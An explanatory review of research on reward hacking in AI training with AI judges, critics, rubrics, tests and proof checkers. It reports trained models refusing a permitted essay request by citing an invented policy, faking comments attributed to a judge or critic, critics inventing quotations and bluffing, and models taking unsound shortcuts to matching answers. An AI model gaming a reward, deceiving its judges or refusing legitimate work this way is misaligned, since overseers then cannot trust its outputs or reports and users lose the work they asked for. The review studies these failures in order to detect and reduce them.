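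A model can exploit both the judge that applies a rubric and the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

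The stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than all the ways an answer can go wrong. The panel isn't ground truth with or without rubrics, but the number of incorrect claims in the answers also rose during training, which supports the verdicts it gave without rubrics.

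### A trick that also fooled stronger judges

Researchers often look for judge hacking by having a stronger judge regrade the work. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) show how this can fail in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train other models on general requests.

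When the small judges gave their scores immediately, the trained models eventually got nearly perfect scores from them but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising too, but the researchers read the answers and found that they were misleading the judge. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. The model refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and added a note saying that it had been right to refuse. All 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. Even after they rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against it, gpt-oss-120b still gave such answers high scores.

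The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may have made gpt-oss-120b especially easy to fool. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the trained model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a standard creative-writing comparison. That result placed the trained model, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5.

### Training with a critic

A critic could make such tricks less effective by pointing them out to the judge. Some early evidence suggested that training helps in debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

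*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested whether a critic reduces judge hacking. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They left the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged throughout. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers had an answer key but, except in one comparison, used it only to measure the results.

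The trained model played two roles, a generator that wrote a solution and a critic that read the solution and wrote a short critique. Each role also had reasoning that neither the other role nor the judge could see. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was right.

The researchers asked the judge for eight separate verdicts to make the reward less noisy. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six of the eight favoured the generator, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. Suppose that solution was wrong and a second critique of it identified the faulty step, so that only two verdicts favoured the generator. The rewards would then be reversed. Training would make critiques like the second one more likely and lower the reward for wrong solutions.

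In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may sometimes argue against a correct solution, as a lawyer might. They accept this because the trained model will later answer without a critic.

### Results of the DeepMind experiment

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
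| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed roughly level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy stayed roughly level |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key, a gain of only about two percentage points. The estimate comes from four training runs with a critic, three without one and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak.

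To find out whether the judge was still doing its job, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *a* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it accepts and *d* the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is

(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.69. If it later accepts 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.33. The share of answers it accepts has risen from 69% to 93%, even though only 70 are still right. The coefficient fell steadily during training with the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer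 with a critic.

When trained without a critic, the generator learned to include comments in its solutions and falsely attribute them to the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When trained with a critic, the generator didn't learn to fake comments, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

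### Why the critiques needed a word limit

In early trials without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards length. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because if right and wrong solutions both lose every vote, both get zero reward and the generator has nothing to learn from.

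The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward for critiques that went over. All three limits worked about equally well. But even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake clearly, so the limit could also cause the judge to miss errors.

Even with the limit, the critic had an advantage because it could read the solution before attacking it, while the generator had to anticipate every attack. The critic learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble over wording and demand a guilty verdict in capital letters. In one version, its instructions included confirming correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did so because it was rewarded only for defeating them.

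The critic was less honest when the judge was weaker. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the generator was allowed to reply, its accuracy returned nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

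Simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to hack the judge even faster. In preliminary trials, a critic that didn't train alongside the generator was no better than no critic.

### Critics that misled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. Their generator's accuracy improved, but their critics learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In one version, the critic learned to approve the solution in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. The generator could still improve because the judge accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones, but the judge's individual verdicts became less reliable.

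Kenton and colleagues think the main difference is that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve and judge most of the problems, which came from an easier set. They suspect Wells and colleagues restricted how long the model could reason for this reason, which made it artificially weak. In the DeepMind experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions. This explanation is plausible, because a critic that meets few wrong solutions can win mainly by bluffing. But the word limit may matter just as much, because the DeepMind critics also came to dominate when they had no word limit.

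### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be worst when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (October 2026) examined whether judge hacking depends on this gap or only on the judge's quality. Wang trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judges did not see the right answers, and they said whether each solution was correct without reasoning first.

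The table shows seven judges of the smaller model, which answered 33% of new problems correctly before training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge and size in billions of parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
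| Llama 3.1, 8 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Every judge became much easier to fool, and the model's accuracy never clearly improved. Within each family, the larger judge was more resistant, but resistance varied greatly among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers later.

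The results suggest that the gap alone does not determine how quickly a judge's rejection rate for wrong answers falls. A judge with 3 billion parameters had a bigger advantage over the smaller model than the 7-billion judge had over the larger one. Yet the 3-billion judge's rejection rate halved after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it solved problems about as well as that model, so the study provides little evidence about the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues.

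Most of the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary solutions with a mistake. In a problem about how many pictures three people drew altogether, the model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

When Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so the judges' verdicts caused its lack of progress in the original training. The smaller model made no clear progress even with true answers, so its failure to improve doesn't show that the verdicts were the cause. The weakest judges' verdicts do seem to have caused its sharp declines, though.

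### Knowing when to stop

Without an answer key to show which version of the model is best, developers see only the reward. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main training runs, the reward peaked at or just before the end, even though the panel's scores for the models trained with the weak judge had peaked much earlier. A developer who relied on the reward would have kept training past the best version. Debate kept accuracy level in the DeepMind experiment, which matters because developers lose little by stopping late if accuracy doesn't fall.

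Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that requires no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. But this sign can't reveal a bad rubric, because it only measures how well the model has learned the rubric it was given.

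Developers can also practise detecting reward hacking with a judge whose weaknesses they know. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge particular biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit them and whether an AI agent can spot this in the training records. As with planted errors, this method covers only the biases that somebody thought to plant.

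Some other ways of training with critics need an answer key from the start. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved a strong model with a weaker model's criticisms, but kept only those that led to a correct revised answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a critic only when its advice led to a correct revision left it poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper fixed this by first rewarding the critic for correct verdicts. Neither method would work on a policy memo, because there is no answer key to check the revised memo against.

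### From mathematics to work without a test

Nobody has shown that the benefits of debate training carry over from mathematics to fields without ground truth. Kenton and colleagues call this the most important open question, since a judge in such fields may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. But mathematics may understate what a critic can do, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a critic may find a real mistake in the reasoning without showing whether the answer is correct.

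Tricks that fool a judge may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When the DeepMind researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model that learned from the judge showed a much smaller difference in reward, even though its accuracy on new problems also dropped. The researchers suggest this is because a trick that works on the judge often works whatever the question is, whereas a mathematical method works only on certain problems.

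For work without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training. The experiment at Meta and Yale shows how this could fail, because a judge that had no part in the training also rated the trained model's refusals highly. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers themselves. A refusal is easy to tell from an essay, but a subtly bad policy recommendation would be much harder to spot.

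## Where tests and reviewers judge the same work

Some work gets both a test and a review, so researchers can see what each one misses. Software is the clearest case. Most large projects run automatic tests on every proposed change to their code and have someone read the change before it is merged, or added to the main version. Maintainers decide what to merge.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had already completed these tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for the results. The model never saw the tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task. Four had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

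| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 50% | 64% |

The tests were good at finding the kind of fault they were written for. Every other kind of fault was about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, although four passing attempts are a very small sample. METR estimated that a developer would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt ready to merge, about a third of the time the original task took.

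METR's staff were not maintainers of these projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects and didn't tell them where each change came from. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest from late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged.

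The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so review is inconsistent in software too. Most of the rejected changes were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated the human-written changes, on average, as 90% of the way to acceptable. They also lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use, and a project's standards can change over time.

The published figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR corrects for the maintainers' strictness by dividing this by 68%, which gives about 55%. It concludes that roughly half of the passing changes were not good enough. The correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted one bad change in ten, the share of good changes would be (0.37 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 47%.

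Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, but maintainers also rejected changes that broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem, which are errors that tests are supposed to catch. Good changes rarely failed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found good ones for only one task. Failing these tests was therefore strong evidence that a change was bad, while passing them was much weaker evidence that it was good.

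Newer models may do better. METR also points out that the models it tested had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. But AI developers also train models on test results, which provides little reward for improving anything the tests don't cover.

### Right answers reached by a shortcut

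An answer key can also pass bad work, because it only checks the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied science problems that AI models solved without doing the reasoning the problem was meant to test. One problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the physics, answered from memory that the shape was a parabola, added a two-line justification, and received full marks.

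AI judges flagged shortcuts like this in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The last two figures include some weak models, and fall to 16.1% and 26.3% when only the strongest version of each model is counted. On the harder problems, models used shortcuts to reach some of the answers that matched the answer key, from 8.2% of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

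To check the AI judges, Ren and colleagues had 21 specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions, one specialist per solution. A panel of up to three AI models agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time (a kappa of about 0.45). It missed 39% of the shortcuts the specialists had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. On a sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46% of the solutions, compared with about 26% for each of the other two. Nobody measured how often two specialists would agree, so some of the panel's apparent errors may be mistakes by the specialists.

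Ren and colleagues treat their rates as minimums because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But that depends on how common shortcuts are. At the same error rates, the panel would flag about 39 of 100 solutions if 50 of them used shortcuts, but about 21 of 100 if only 10 did. The rates for the models that take the fewest shortcuts could therefore be too high. (The panel's usual false-alarm rate may be below 17%, though, because the researchers deliberately chose many solutions that an earlier AI auditor had flagged.)

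Some shortcuts are also not clearly faults. Another problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. The model took the sixth root, looked for primes near it and multiplied them until a set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it. But a number can be split into primes in only one way, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right. The shortcut matters to someone using the problem to test how well the model reasons, but not to someone who just needs the primes.

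Other shortcuts leave the answer itself in doubt. When asked for a formula for a sequence, one model listed the first few terms and guessed the formula from their resemblance to a known pattern, without showing that the pattern would continue.

When the researchers told three models to plan their derivation, mark any guesses and give up if they couldn't solve a problem properly, the models' accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived, according to the panel, fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost correct answers therefore came from shortcuts, though the instruction also seems to have made the models give up on some problems they could have solved.

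The specialists also found mistakes in the tests, which depend on the judgement of the people who wrote them. About 3% of the problems the specialists saw had a wrong official answer or were impossible to solve.

### Research in which only the engineering succeeded

Tests can check some parts of a research paper, but other parts need a reviewer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had researchers who had written those papers review the results as if for a leading conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI and a further budget for experiments. They couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public.

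The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and found no faked or hidden data. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect when a certain kind of AI model is given data that differ from its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments had run correctly, so no test of the code would have revealed the problem.

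The agents had help from AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. For example, it objected that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work, but it listed this among many smaller complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed to run better experiments or start again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

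Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the stricter AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human verdicts have weaknesses too, since they cover only two papers and come from reviewers who knew that an AI had written the papers and who had already chosen their own approach to the question. Still, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, and some faults needed no expertise to see. For example, both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, although the agents' instructions included strict limits on length.

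### What a proof checker settles

The strongest test available is a machine-checked proof. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove it, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Experts in Lean and in Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They relied on four findings:

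1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that formal statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Computers can settle the last three. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that two independently written checkers accepted it. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because a file could otherwise assume the conclusion and "prove" it in one line. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, but dozens of other people compiled the proof and got the same result.

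The first finding depends on people. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is exactly ½. Suppose someone typing this into Lean accidentally limited it to zeros with a real part greater than 1. There aren't any, so the statement would be true and easy to prove, and every checker would accept the proof. Only someone who knew what the hypothesis was supposed to say would notice that the proof didn't establish it.

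There is little risk here that the statement was worded to suit the proof. Mathematicians had added it to Mathlib before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts in number theory had reviewed it carefully.

The release also proves three related theorems about a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, using its own statements of them. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, two of these statements depend on a strict inequality. If either used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", it would cover some real zeros that don't fit the pattern and would be false. A reader therefore has to check every symbol, but the four statements total only about twenty lines. The reader also has to trust the underlying Mathlib definitions, which other mathematicians use and check.

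Marro and colleagues argued earlier in 2026 that machine-checked proofs can't solve the problem of judging very capable AI. They wrote that people could check a short proof without a machine, and that a proof too long to read would force people to trust the AI that wrote it. The Riemann proof is a good counterexample to the second claim. It is far too long to read, but nobody has to trust Claude, because separate programs check it and would reject a false step no matter who wrote it. Marro and colleagues' other objections still hold. A formal statement may not match what its author meant, and a lot of important work can't be put into a formal language.

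### Critics that can run a test

A critic can often test part of a piece of work even when no test covers all of it. One solution in Ren and colleagues' study included a claim to have checked exhaustively that a certain number was prime. An AI auditor accepted the claim, but a human specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867, so it is not prime.

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, measured how much a critic gains from being able to run code. In their main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 planned how to clean a messy data table, such as one of restaurant inspections. A second copy of the model criticised the plan, and the first copy revised it. The score was the share of planned steps that applied to columns that exist in the table.

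| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 81.4% |
| Model checks its own plan by running code | 80.1% |
| Critic without code | 74.3% |
| Critic that can run code | 81.7% |
| Critic that can run code, and the model accepts only objections that cite specific data | 86.7% |

The critic that couldn't run code made the plans worse. In a sample of these exchanges, the model accepted 95% of the critic's points, and about half of the steps it added as a result had no basis in the data. Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential, because the model didn't improve its plans by checking its own work with the same tools. But without the rule about citing data, the critic that could run code did only slightly better than the model checking itself, so the rule seems to have mattered at least as much as the separate critic. The score is also narrow, since a step can apply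 to a real column and still do the wrong thing to it.

The same kind of critic raised Claude's F1 score from 0.19 to 0.47 on a different task, finding errors that researchers had planted in tables. It did so even without running code. It could compare each suspected error with the table.

Parmar and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let *g* be the share of the first model's outputs that are right, *c* the share that the critic judges correctly, and *r* the chance that the first model successfully repairs an error the critic has found. Criticism helps when it rescues more wrong outputs than it spoils right ones:

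(1 − *g*) × *c* × *r* > *g* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are right, the critic judges 80% correctly, and half of the repairs succeed. The critic finds 32 of the 40 errors, and the model fixes 16 of them. The critic also objects to 12 of the 60 right outputs, which the model then spoils, so the net gain is 4. If 80 outputs had been right, the model would have fixed 8 and spoiled 16, a net loss of 8. A critic that improves a weak model's outputs can therefore make a strong model's outputs worse. This calculation assumes that the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs and that the first model accepts every objection, as Claude nearly did.

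### Nineteen comparisons of debate

Parmar and colleagues then applied this idea to 19 published comparisons from eight papers, most of which tested some form of debate or criticism between AI models. Debate helped where the critic could check a claim against objective evidence. Accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on arithmetic, 8.0 on school mathematics and 15.9 on a task about valid chess moves. A system that used test results to revise short programs gained 10.9 points. Results were mixed on general-knowledge and medical questions, where the critic had no reliable way to look up the answer.

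This pattern fits the debate experiments described earlier, in which an objection helped when the judge could check it. But the analysis is less rigorous than it sounds. For the published comparisons, Parmar and colleagues labelled each task "high" or "low" after the results were known, instead of measuring how accurate the critics were. Some of the labels are debatable, such as "high" for translation, where translators often disagree about what counts as an error. They also report no false positives, while acknowledging that debate made no difference on some tasks where they expected it to help, which most people would call false positives. The analysis reasonably summarises what has worked so far, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict new results.

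The chess and programming results also don't show how much the debate itself contributed. If a program can run the tests, a list of the failures may be almost as useful as a critic's arguments about them. Parmar and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence because it included a model that had the tools but no critic.

### Small claims of error

Marro and colleagues ran a contest between AI models without an answer key. They accepted an answer unless a judge upheld an objection to it, a standard they call "critique-resilient" correctness. The judge only has to decide whether one particular step follows from the one before, not whether a whole 50-page proof is right.

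A critic can make three kinds of objection. The answer may contain an error, such as a claim with a counterexample. It may leave out so much that nobody could check it with reasonable effort; allowing this objection prevents a model from winning by being vague. Or the question may be faulty, in which case the contest drops it and neither side wins. The model that sets a question must also answer it, and that answer has to survive criticism from all the other models. This rule is meant to discourage impossible questions.

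The critics objected to 618 answers in the main contest. The AI judges upheld the great majority of the objections and passed only 44 cases to human experts. With so few cases to review, the organisers could afford to hire experts with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science.

Under this definition, whether an answer counts as correct depends on how capable the critics are and how hard they have looked for errors. An answer that survives today may fail next year, when someone runs the contest again with better models. Marro and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a stronger critic can re-examine old answers without anyone writing a new answer key.

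They estimated how many errors the critics had missed by looking for surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, since at least one answer in such a pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers (4.2%) to be incompatible. The rate was 14 to 18% among pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% among pairs from the strongest models. That low rate is encouraging but may be misleading, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other. Strong models from different companies often do make the same mistakes, as the panels of AI judges showed.

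Some of the faults in Kirgis and colleagues' AI-written papers would have counted as small claims of error. For example, anyone can check that a paper tested six statistics and then drew a conclusion about all possible ones. Under Marro and colleagues' rule, that objection alone would have been enough to reject the paper, however many minor complaints came with it. The human reviewers also found both papers of limited interest, but a critic can't prove that by pointing to a single step in a paper.
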